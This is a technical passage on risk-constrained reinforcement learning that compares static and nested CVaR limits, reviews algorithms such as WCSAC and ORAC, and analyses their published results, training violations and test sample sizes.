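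*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes a trade-off between static risk measures, which are easy to interpret, and nested ones, which are hard to interpret but are time-consistent and lead to Bellman-like equations. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that nested risk compounds poor outcomes at every step.

For example, suppose each of ten independent steps has a 0.1 probability of being unsafe, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The nested CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 10, because the worst tenth of outcomes at every step is unsafe, although all ten steps are unsafe in only one episode in ten billion. The static CVaR is only about 2.85. The policy would therefore violate a nested limit of 5, even though only about 0.015 per cent of its episodes have more than five unsafe steps. Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than static CVaR. In the example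 with A and B, the nested value is 5 and the static value is 6.25.

The conflict arises at every tail level ε strictly between 0 and 1. CVaR equals the mean at ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε goes to zero. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), under fairly general assumptions, the mean and the worst case are the only time-consistent measures among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the total. A coherent measure satisfies several standard conditions, including that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

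A static CVaR limit therefore works as a commitment made at the start of the episode. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) treats it this way, but also cites a result that static CVaR is time-consistent relative to a CVaR whose tail level changes during the episode. In the example, the level of 0.1 becomes 0.05 at A and 0.15 at B, because 5% of episodes from A and 15% of episodes from B belong to the worst tenth overall. The right sequence of levels is hard to derive in general, and there may be other ways to define consistency. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that a static measure can have several sets of step-by-step equations, and that the meaning of time consistency depends on which set one uses.

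### Dividing the tail level between states

If the tail level changes from state to state, an algorithm could treat the current level as part of the state. The calculation for A and B is a case of a general formula:

CVaR_ε(C) = max Σₛ (pₛεₛ/ε) CVaR_εₛ(C | s).

Here pₛ is the probability that the next state is s, and the maximum is over all levels εₛ from 0 to 1 whose average, weighted by pₛ, is ε. With levels of 0.05 and 0.15, the sum is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25.

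Chow, Tamar and others used this decomposition in 2015 to search for the best policy, as did several later algorithms, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy but can fail to find the best one, even with a finer grid of levels.

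Their counterexample uses rewards, so a higher CVaR is better. The tail level is 0.5, which makes CVaR the average of the lowest half of outcomes. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always receives 10.

- With the certain 0, the worst half of episodes are those that start in the first state, so the CVaR is 0.
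- With the gamble, 20 per cent of episodes pay −50, and the rest of the worst half pays 10. The CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4. It picks the best action in the first state separately for each tail level, taking the certain 0 at levels below 0.6 and the gamble at levels above. The least favourable level is 0.6, where the value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real policy cannot change its action based on the weight that the CVaR calculation later gives each state.

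Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute the failure to an inconsistency between levels and actions. The levels assigned along an episode must reproduce the weights in the true CVaR, have the right average at each step, and lead the policy to take the actions it took. In this example, the true CVaR of the policy that takes the certain 0 puts all its weight on the first state, which requires a level of 1 there. But at level 1 the computed policy would gamble, so no assignment meets all the conditions.

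Godbout and Durand prove that this error never puts the computed value below the policy's true CVaR of reward, so the method can make a policy look safer than it is. The error is zero for policies that ignore the level. Godbout and Durand also prove that a single level-dependent policy cannot always be optimal for every initial level. In one problem, initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each target level, which WCSAC already does by fixing ε in advance.

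Hau and colleagues' result does not affect methods that add the accumulated cost to the state, such as the running budget of Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues described above. Nor does it affect VaR, for which Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition holds even when searching for the best policy. The probability that C exceeds some number z is the average of the probabilities from each next state. It is at most ε exactly when each state can have an allowance εₛ that covers its own probability, with an average allowance of at most ε. Therefore

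VaR_ε(C) = min over allowances of {max over s of VaR_εₛ(C | s)}.

For costs, the policy and the allowances are both chosen to minimise VaR, so an algorithm can choose them in either order. The formula for CVaR minimises over policies but maximises over levels, and swapping the order of a minimum and a maximum can change the answer.

This is an advantage of VaR, but it does not yet provide a method for the problem here. The theorem covers finite problems in which VaR is the only objective, with no separate reward. An algorithm based on it would also have to give the policy the remaining allowance as an input, which WCSAC does not do.

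### Acting on CVaR at every step

WCSAC uses the same ε in every state, and its actor always prefers actions with a lower Γ. Lim and Malik (2022) show in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that algorithms that choose the action with the best CVaR at each step can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) notes that actor-critic methods that train the actor on the critic's CVaR, such as that of Tang and colleagues, act similarly. Lim and Malik's result does not apply directly to WCSAC, which also has a separate reward and an entropy bonus, but the cost term in WCSAC's actor loss has the same weakness.

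Suppose the first step costs 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the gamble has a CVaR of 10, so an agent that minimizes CVaR at each step always chooses the certain cost of 2. The CVaR of its whole episode is 22.

The agent would do better to gamble after a bad first step. Those episodes already make up the worst tenth, so only their average cost matters, and the gamble has an average cost of 1. The CVaR of the whole episode is then 21. If the limit were 21.5, this agent would not find the policy that meets it, so a training run that ends above the limit does not show that the limit is impossible to meet. If a run ends with a true CVaR within the limit, the bound on the breach probability holds even if the policy is not optimal.

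Lim and Malik's remedy combines a threshold that moves during the episode with a new Bellman operator. The optimal CVaR policy is a fixed point of this operator, so an update leaves it unchanged. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), which proposes a rival method, objects that Lim and Malik do not prove that repeated updates converge to this point. The threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in the critic also affect it. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* adds that the method's behaviour is generally unknown until the policy is optimal.

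## How much reward does a limit on tail risk cost?

A constrained policy can get less reward than an unconstrained one because the limit rules out the most rewarding behaviour. That loss is unavoidable, but training can add to it. The cost critic may overestimate the tail, which keeps the policy further below the limit than necessary, or the agent may stop exploring before it finds a good policy within the limit. Published results rarely separate these losses, but two comparisons can help to do so. If the measured CVaR is well below d, the policy is taking less tail risk than the limit allows and may be giving up reward unnecessarily. If another policy meets the same limit and gets more reward, the limit does not explain the difference.

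In the one-peaked SpyGame, we can calculate how much the limit itself reduces reward. A mission with boldness a brings an average reward of 0.25 + a + 0.25a². Moving the limit from the mean to CVaR at ε = 0.1 lowers the highest permitted a from 0.25 to about 0.238. The total reward over 100 missions then falls from 51.6 to 50.2, a loss of less than 3 per cent. Yang and colleagues found both critics over-cautious at low ε, and any further loss there came from training.

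### StaticEnv, 2021

In the first WCSAC paper, Yang and colleagues tested the Gaussian critic in StaticEnv, a map with one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a random starting position. The robot earned reward for progress towards the goal and lost 0.2 at every step, so detours reduced its total reward. The cost limit was 15. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds and ran each final policy 100 times, for 300 test runs per algorithm.

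| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR at ε = 0.1 | The measure it limits | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no limit) | 21.7 | 56.5 | – | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 14.3 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on the mean, averaging 14.3 unsafe steps per episode, but nearly all of them came from the worst tenth of episodes, which averaged 141.8. The other episodes averaged about 0.1. Its tail was much worse than that of plain soft actor-critic, which often crossed the hazard but seldom stayed in it for long.

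WCSAC at ε = 0.9 had lower cost and higher return than SAC-Lagrangian. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable return, so SAC-Lagrangian must have missed the best policy available to it, unless the difference is chance. Time in the hazard also reduces reward in this task, which probably explains part of the difference. At 0.2 per step, SAC-Lagrangian's unsafe steps reduced its return by about 2.9 per episode on average, so avoiding a few disastrous episodes raises return as well as lowering cost.

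At ε = 0.1 the return fell to −0.43, from 0.97 with plain soft actor-critic. This drop of 1.4 amounts to seven extra steps per episode if both robots reach the goal. The policy used 14.3 of its allowance of 15, so there is little sign of over-caution. The policies at ε = 0.9 and 0.5, by contrast, used less than a third of theirs.

The returns are also noisy. A single test run that lasted the full 1,000 steps would lose 200 and lower an average over 300 runs by about 0.67, which is more than the difference between WCSAC's returns at neighbouring values of ε. Yang and colleagues give no spreads for these results, so the ordering of the returns is less convincing than that of the costs.

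### The quantile critic on harder tasks

The journal version of WCSAC used ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per algorithm, and removed the penalty of 0.2 per step. It added two tasks with randomly placed obstacles. In PointGoal a simple robot drives to a goal, and in CarButton a car-like robot has to press the right button while avoiding moving objects. These are the results for the quantile critic, next to plain soft actor-critic:

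| Task and limit | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv, 8 | SAC | 0.87 | 18.53 | 19.11 |
| | Quantile, ε = 1 | 0.46 | 7.83 | 9.61 |
| | Quantile, ε = 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.10 | 7.18 |
| PointGoal, 25 | SAC | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 |
| | Quantile, ε = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 |
| | Quantile, ε = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 |
| CarButton, 25 | SAC | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
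| | Quantile, ε = 1 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| | Quantile, ε = 0.5 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

Every constrained policy in the table met the limit it was trained on. (The Gaussian versions earned more in the two harder tasks, but only by exceeding their limits.)

The limit on the mean accounted for most of the lost reward. In PointGoal, it reduced the return by 13.4, and moving to ε = 0.5 reduced it by another 6.2. In CarButton, the limit on the mean reduced the return by 20.0, and limiting the tail reduced it by only 0.8 more because there was almost no return left to lose. A return of 0.64 in CarButton is close to what a robot would earn by never moving, which is about zero. Yang and colleagues say that the cost constraints severely limit the search for high-reward policies in this task.

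The loss of return seems to depend on how far the limit lies below the unconstrained policy's cost. Plain soft actor-critic's mean cost was 2.3 times the limit in StaticEnv and 2.5 times in PointGoal, and the quantile version at ε = 1 kept a little over half of the return in both. In CarButton, the mean cost was 8 times the limit, and the quantile version kept 7 per cent of the return. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the ratio of cost to limit is easy to measure before any constrained training.

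The policies in these runs were only modestly over-cautious, using between 81 and 90 per cent of their CVaR allowance at ε = 0.5. Some of the lost reward still came from the search failing to find better policies. In PointGoal, PPO with a multiplier reached a reward of 17.81 at a mean cost of 24.47, so at least one policy within the limit on the mean earns at least 2.3 more than the policy the quantile version found.

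### Ten tasks with Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

The results of Keswani and colleagues look more favourable. Their algorithm, Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, trains three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to each update of their weights. The noise is meant to keep the critics different and stop them settling on poor solutions. Keswani and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, using five seeds and 30 test episodes per policy. Four are navigation tasks. The other six are velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for moving forwards and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit.

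The table compares it with whichever rival had the highest return among those with a mean cost of at most 25. Mean costs are in brackets.

| Task | Safe Langevin | Best rival within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3,104 (3.6) | WCSAC, 2,846 (10.6) |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,828 (0.0) | WCSAC, 2,814 (0.0) |
| Walker2dVelocity | 3,004 (5.1) | TD3-Lagrangian, 2,873 (23.6) |
| HopperVelocity | 1,293 (12.5) | WCSAC, 1,040 (15.4) |
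| SwimmerVelocity | 13.1 (2.4) | TD3-Lagrangian, 21.2 (15.4) |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5,184 (0.0) | SAC-PID, 5,428 (0.2) |
| CarCircle1 | 17.7 (8.9) | SAC-PID, 28.4 (11.3) |
| CarGoal1 | 22.2 (10.1) | SAC-PID, 23.9 (21.5) |
| PointCircle1 | 46.7 (19.2) | TD3-Lagrangian, 69.6 (4.0) |
| PointGoal1 | 11.0 (16.9) | TD3-PID, 16.4 (17.4) |

Safe Langevin kept its mean cost at or below 25 in every task. It earned the highest reward in four of the six velocity tasks, but earned less than the best competing method in the other two and in all four navigation tasks.

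Those rival methods limit only the mean cost, but this looser limit does not explain their higher returns in HumanoidVelocity, CarCircle1 and PointCircle1. Their average costs in these tasks were below 12.5. Because costs cannot be negative and these experiments use ε = 0.5, their CVaR was at most 12.5/0.5 = 25, which meets the tail limit. In PointCircle1, TD3-Lagrangian's return was 50% higher than Safe Langevin's and its mean cost was about a fifth as large, so the tail limit did not force Safe Langevin's lower return.

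The same arithmetic shows that WCSAC was too cautious on PointGoal1. It earned a reward of 5.5 at a mean cost of 3.2, so its CVaR at ε = 0.5 was at most about 6.3, a quarter of the limit.

Keswani and colleagues also trained their algorithm at ε = 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Average cost fell as ε fell, and at ε = 1 it often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. Returns stayed competitive at every level, so they conclude that a lower ε need not make the policy overly conservative. Their evidence consists of training curves for return and average cost, and they did not measure the tail itself. Their result seems to contradict the journal version of WCSAC, where return in PointGoal fell 40 per cent between ε = 1 and ε = 0.5, but the reward lost to a tail limit depends heavily on the task.

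### Why some tasks make caution cheap

A robot under a speed limit can keep most of its reward by running just below the limit at every step, but there is no similar way to keep most of the reward when a robot has to reach goals scattered among hazards.

Tetteh and Fleming compared locomotion and navigation tasks with a limit of 25 on CVaR at ε = 0.1. Their soft actor-critic used quantile cost critics and a fixed multiplier for each task. Its return was 2,868 with a CVaR of 0 on HalfCheetah, and 2,877 with a CVaR of 1.0 on Hopper. On Ant, its return was 2,656 with a CVaR of 0.9, while SAC-Lagrangian's was 2,909 with a CVaR of 6.1. On Walker2d, one of five seeds exceeded the limit, with a CVaR of 28.3. In the four navigation tasks, neither this algorithm nor the Lagrangian versions of soft actor-critic and PPO met the limit. Their average returns were at most 8, and their average CVaRs were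 at least 76.

They attribute the contrast to how often an episode is both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, every test episode stayed within the limit of 25, and the median return was 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7 per cent of all episodes were safe, far too few to control risk in the worst tenth of episodes.

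Tetteh and Fleming varied the difficulty within one task by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1 while keeping the multiplier fixed. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. These results are only suggestive, because the experiment used a single seed, the result for two hazards broke the pattern, and no setting met the limit. They also acknowledge that every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, so other differences between the two groups of tasks could be the cause.

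### Optimistic exploration

A cautious agent can also lose reward because it never discovers a safe policy that earns more. Suppose the cost critic overestimates the cost of a safe route that the agent has rarely tried. The actor avoids the route, so the replay buffer gains no new data about it and the error persists. An underestimate tends to correct itself, because the agent takes the route and collects data on its cost.

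*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if one is present, and the agent cannot see in advance whether there is a guard. The long route always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5 and ε is 0.05. With a guard in 15 per cent of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which satisfies a limit on the mean, but its CVaR is 20, so only the long route satisfies the tail limit. The agent loses 1 reward for each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal. Leaving aside a small exploration bonus, even a very slow trip along the long route therefore earns −16, compared with −32 for never arriving.

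WCSAC often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long route's cost. Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), trains its policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a second, more adventurous policy. At each step in the environment, it does the following:

1. It takes the average of two reward critics and adds β_R times their standard deviation. The result is high for actions whose reward is uncertain.
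2. It trains several quantile cost critics, and for each quantile subtracts β_C times their standard deviation from their average. Averaging the results over the tail gives an optimistic CVaR, Γ̂.
3. It replaces λ with λ − (d − Γ̂), or with zero if that is negative. Cost therefore counts for less where the optimistic CVaR is within the limit, and for more where it is not.
4. It computes the direction in which a change of action would most increase the optimistic reward minus the weighted optimistic CVaR, and shifts the mean of the policy's action distribution that way.
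5. It samples an action around the shifted mean, with the original policy's spread.

For example, suppose two cost critics estimate the CVaR of the long route at 4 and 10. Their average is 7, which WCSAC would count as a violation because the limit is 5. Their standard deviation is 3, so with β_C = 2, the value used in the maze, the optimistic CVaR is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. The weight on cost then falls by 4, and the agent is more likely to try the route. If both critics put the short route at 20, their standard deviation is zero, so the optimistic CVaR is also 20 and the weight rises by 15. The size of the shift in step 4 shrinks to zero over training, so the exploratory policy becomes the ordinary one.

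When a guard was present in 15 per cent of episodes, ORAC learned the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. At 10 per cent, ORAC learned it in eight runs and WCSAC in three. SAC-Lagrangian always took the short route.

ORAC's clear benefit over WCSAC is that fewer runs get stuck. McCarthy and colleagues also report that it converged faster at the higher guard probability, in 230,000 steps against 308,000, but they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the four failed runs, WCSAC averaged 180,000 steps, which is faster than ORAC. At the lower guard probability, ORAC's successful runs were faster, at about 204,000 steps against 250,000.

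The gains are smaller outside the maze. The next tests used shortened versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400 steps, a limit of 10 and ten seeds. McCarthy and colleagues gave both algorithms a CVaR estimate based on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for these tests, because WCSAC had exceeded the limit with its usual quantile average. On PointGoal1, the new estimate lowered WCSAC's CVaR from 14.3 to 9.0, which met the limit, and reduced its return from 34.9 to 33.9, a loss of only about 3 per cent.

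| Task and ε | WCSAC: return | WCSAC: CVaR | ORAC: return | ORAC: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 10.6 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.4 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 12.7 |

All four differences in return are smaller than the spread between ORAC's runs. On PointButton1 at ε = 0.5, ORAC met the limit and WCSAC did not, but this result depends on ORAC's settings. Changing β_R from 4 to 2 or 5, or β_C from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, took ORAC over the limit, although those tests used only four seeds.

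In CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use, the agent must keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid. At ε = 0.05, WCSAC scored −1,418 and ORAC −1,299, both within the cost limit. SAC-Lagrangian scored −606 but exceeded the limit even on average. ORAC's optimistic exploration recovered about 15 per cent of the difference between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian. Nobody has calculated the best policy within the limit, so it is unknown how much of the remaining difference is unavoidable.

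Later work is mixed on whether the exploration matters. Tetteh and Fleming included a similar shift of the action in their algorithm, and when they removed it, every seed stayed within the limit on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that the exploration made little difference in navigation tasks, where they consider underestimated cost the main bottleneck and more optimism about cost is therefore unlikely to help.

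They also tested ORAC's exploration in simulated driving, with a cost of 10 for a collision and a limit of only 0.01. In an overtaking task, the resulting policy ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test episodes, so optimistic exploration did not prevent a very cautious policy. There were also 3,215 collisions and departures from the road during training. Li and colleagues' alternative, COX-Q, adjusts the direction of the shift so that it should not lower predicted reward or raise predicted cost, and shortens the shift when predicted cost would exceed the limit. COX-Q had no time-outs and about as many test collisions as ORAC (99 against 97), and its collisions and road departures in training fell to 1,665. Each method was trained only once, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference in time-outs is large.

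Pessimistic reward estimates can also limit exploration. When Keswani and colleagues used the lowest prediction among all their reward critics, instead of averaging the lower prediction from each pair, the agent failed to learn an effective policy on Walker2d.

### Choosing ε and d

Lowering ε while keeping d fixed can tighten the limit far more than a designer intends. If all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes, a CVaR limit of 15 at ε = 0.1 allows a mean cost of only 1.5. This roughly matches the result in StaticEnv, where WCSAC's mean cost at ε = 0.1 was 1.4. A d taken from a mean-cost benchmark, such as the usual 25, is therefore a poor default when ε is small. It makes more sense to set d to the episode cost that would count as a breach, and ε to the tolerable share of episodes that breach it.

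The ε used in training can differ from the ε in the safety requirement. If costs cannot be negative, a CVaR limit of d at ε = 0.5 guarantees a limit of 5d at ε = 0.1, because the total cost in the worst tenth of episodes cannot exceed the total in the worst half. In StaticEnv, the policy trained at ε = 0.5 had a CVaR of 3.6 at that level, which implies at most 18 at ε = 0.1, and the measured value was 17.9. A designer who needed 15 at ε = 0.1 could have trained with a limit of 3 at ε = 0.5 and estimated the CVaR from five times as much of the distribution. This works well when nearly all the cost is in the worst few episodes. When costs are spread evenly, as for the quantile version in PointGoal, the policy would have to be much safer than necessary.

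Training once without a limit and once at ε = 1 is also worthwhile before trying anything stricter. If the return is already near zero at ε = 1, as in CarButton, a lower ε will not produce a useful policy, and the designer has to raise d, change the task or find a better algorithm. Very strict levels can remove most of the return even where the robot can still move. At ε = 0.02, Canary kept about 6 per cent of the unconstrained return on EcoAnt. If the return is acceptable but the measured CVaR is far below d, as for WCSAC at ε = 0.9 in StaticEnv, the designer can raise the limit used in training and check that the CVaR on fresh episodes stays within the original limit.

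## Where does the limit fail in training and testing?

Testing on fresh episodes is necessary because training can settle on an unsafe policy without any obvious sign of trouble. This happened to the Gaussian version of WCSAC in the two harder navigation tasks of Yang and colleagues' journal paper, both with a limit of 25:

| Task | Tail level in training | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
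| PointGoal | 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 |
| PointGoal | 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 |
| CarButton | 1 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| CarButton | 0.5 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |

In StaticEnv, the easiest task, the version trained at ε = 0.5 met its limit of 8 with a CVaR of 7.30.

### When the cost critic is wrong

In PointGoal and CarButton, the multiplier λ quickly settled at a small value while costs stayed far above the limit. Yang and colleagues normally read a small, stable λ as a sign that the policy roughly satisfies the constraint, but they suggest that here the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe. WCSAC lowers λ when its critic underestimates cost. The agent then spends more time in hazards when this earns reward, and the extra costs enter the replay buffer. If the critic's estimates rise too little in response, the average Γ stays at or below the discounted limit of about 2.5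 and λ stays small.

The error must have been large. If the costs in PointGoal were spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a mean of 37.23 would correspond to a discounted future cost of about 3.7, so an estimate of 2.5 would be a third too low. In CarButton, the same estimate would be less than half the true value.

In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to λ changing too slowly to reflect the current policy. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a faster multiplier helps only if Γ is above the limit and λ is lagging. If Γ is below the limit, it just lowers λ sooner. The flat curves of λ fit the first explanation better.

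Yang and colleagues also point out that the costs in these tasks were not normally distributed, but this explains at most part of the problem. At ε = 1, the Gaussian formula uses only the predicted mean, yet the Gaussian version still exceeded the limit in PointGoal, with a mean cost of 40.39, while the quantile version met it. The predicted mean was therefore probably too low.

Nor was the failure confined to the tail. In PointGoal at ε = 0.5, the costlier half of the test episodes averaged 38.29 and all episodes averaged 37.23, so the cheaper half averaged 36.17. No episode in the cheaper half can have cost more than 38.29. It follows that at least 92 per cent of all episodes exceeded the limit of 25. (This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' remark that this version produced "some unsafe trajectories".)

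In the quantile version, λ changed drastically early in training before the policies settled within the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improved exploration and reduced overfitting, but they did not test this.

Updating λ from real episodes would break this loop. Miranda and Bernardino's *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* made this change for robots that see only camera images, because updates from the replay buffer were unstable and often led to unsafe policies. With this change, however, the method limited the average cost instead of CVaR.

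### Violations during training

WCSAC does not ensure safety during training, so the agent may cause a lot of harm while learning even if its final policy is safe. Without prior knowledge of the environment, the agent has to experience costs before the critic can predict them. In StaticEnv, early policies sometimes drove into the hazard and got stuck there. Some implementations also delay the response to violations. For example, Keswani and colleagues keep λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, or 100 full-length episodes.

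A limit per episode does not limit the total number of unsafe steps during training. Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps in PointGoal, or 4,500 full-length episodes. An agent that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode would take 112,500 in total. That many would hardly matter in a simulator, but they could rule out training on a physical robot.

Trust-region methods bound how much worse the policy can become in one update. For *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, the bound has the form

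true CVaR of the new policy ≤ predicted CVaR + K × D(old, new) × D(current, new),

where "old" stands for the policy that collected the data. D is the largest difference between two policies' action distributions in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor K includes 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the most that a single action can change expected future cost. At γ = 0.99 this is 39,600A, so even with both distances at 0.01 the bound allows an error of about 4A. The practical algorithm leaves this term out, as described above, and so loses the guarantee.

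The bound also doesn't cover the total number of violations over many updates. In a navigation task based on PointGoal1, the trust-region method's final policies had about 0.7 violations per 1,000 steps, but training produced 45,238 violations. Doubling the data used in each update reduced that total to 27,951. The paper attributes this to more accurate updates early in training, when most policies are still unsafe.

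Other methods check each action before the agent executes it. McCarthy and colleagues note that these methods rely on strict assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the environment or a policy already known to be safe, and may make the agent explore too cautiously. Their own algorithm, ORAC, does not guarantee safe exploration.

### When the limit is out of reach

More training does not help if no policy can meet the limit. Keswani and colleagues may have encountered such a limit in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with randomly generated roads and traffic. Each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.1. A limit of 0.1 on the mean allows one such event in ten episodes, while the same limit on CVaR at ε = 0.5, the level used in their main experiments, allows only one in twenty.

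Every method finished training above the limit. Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic had the lowest average cost, and both it and WCSAC clearly outperformed the other methods. Keswani and colleagues attribute the failures to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. That is plausible, but the failure of several algorithms does not prove that no policy could meet the limit. For example, a parked car might meet it while earning almost no reward, unless other vehicles hit it.

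If no policy can meet the limit, λ does not converge. When every policy exceeds the limit by at least some g > 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is at most the highest possible return minus λg. This bound decreases indefinitely as λ grows, so the updates keep raising λ.

For example, suppose the lowest achievable CVaR is 0.3, the limit is 0.1 and the step size is 0.05. Then λ rises by at least 0.01 per update and reaches 100 within 10,000 updates. When λ is 100, a difference of 0.01 in predicted cost counts as much as a difference of 1 in reward, so small errors in the cost critic can decide which action the policy prefers. Since costs cannot be negative, λ can fall by at most 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per update, so it would need at least 20,000 updates to return to zero. Returns in MetaDrive stayed high, so λ had presumably not grown this large when training ended.

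Capping λ stops the growth, but once λ reaches the cap, the penalty is fixed and the policy may still exceed the limit. A λ that keeps rising is a warning that the limit may be impossible to meet, but it isn't proof, because the critic may be overestimating costs or training may have failed to find a suitable policy. A designer can investigate by training a policy to minimise cost alone and measuring its CVaR. If that policy meets the limit, the limit is achievable, though perhaps with little reward.

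Giving up reward does not always make the tail safe. With Tetteh and Fleming's quantile critic, described above, the tail stayed far over the limit on PointGoal1 even when the return was close to zero. Three other ways of strengthening the constraint failed there in the same way:

- restricting the pursuit of reward to states that a critic predicts are safe;
- adding the remaining cost allowance to the state;
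- updating λ from the CVaR of recent episodes.

There were 29 training runs on PointGoal1 across the four methods. Nine runs on PointButton1, using either the last method in the list or the quantile critic, were no more successful, and their CVaR was between 200 and 420.

One possible reason is that a robot that barely moves can still get stuck in a hazard. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm had a return of −0.4 and stayed within the limit of 25 in 94 of 100 episodes. But its CVaR at ε = 0.1 was 116.2, so the other six episodes had an average cost of at least 177.

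### How many test episodes are enough?

Small tests can easily miss such episodes. Yang and colleagues' 2021 test in StaticEnv used 300 runs per algorithm, so each estimate of CVaR at ε = 0.1 depends on 30 episodes. WCSAC's estimate was 14.3, just within the limit of 15. If one of those 30 episodes had cost 60 instead of 14.3, the estimate would have been 15.8.

For n independent episodes and a continuous cost distribution, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

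√[(s² + (1 − ε)(CVaR − VaR)²)/(εn)],

where s is the standard deviation of the costs above VaR. If s and the difference between CVaR and VaR are both 10, then 300 episodes at ε = 0.1 give a standard error of about 2.5, and a 95 per cent interval of about 5 either way. An interval of 1 either way would require about 7,300 episodes.

CVaR estimates from small samples also tend to be too low. The estimate is the minimum over η of a sample average, and the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values. Tetteh and Fleming's third method used only the last ten episodes to update λ, so its estimate of CVaR at ε = 0.1 was the highest cost among them. For independent episodes with exponentially distributed costs, this estimate is 11 per cent too low on average. A multiplier updated from it will tend to penalise tail risk too little.

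Testing the breach probability p is simpler. If n independent episodes contain no breach, setting the probability of that outcome, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n. The earlier example with 299 episodes uses this rule. The table shows how many episodes are needed to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below ε, depending on how many breaches occur in the test.

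| ε | No breaches | One breach | Two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, 3,000 episodes take three million steps, as many as a full training run in the 2021 experiments. The designer should also choose the number of episodes in advance, because running more until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

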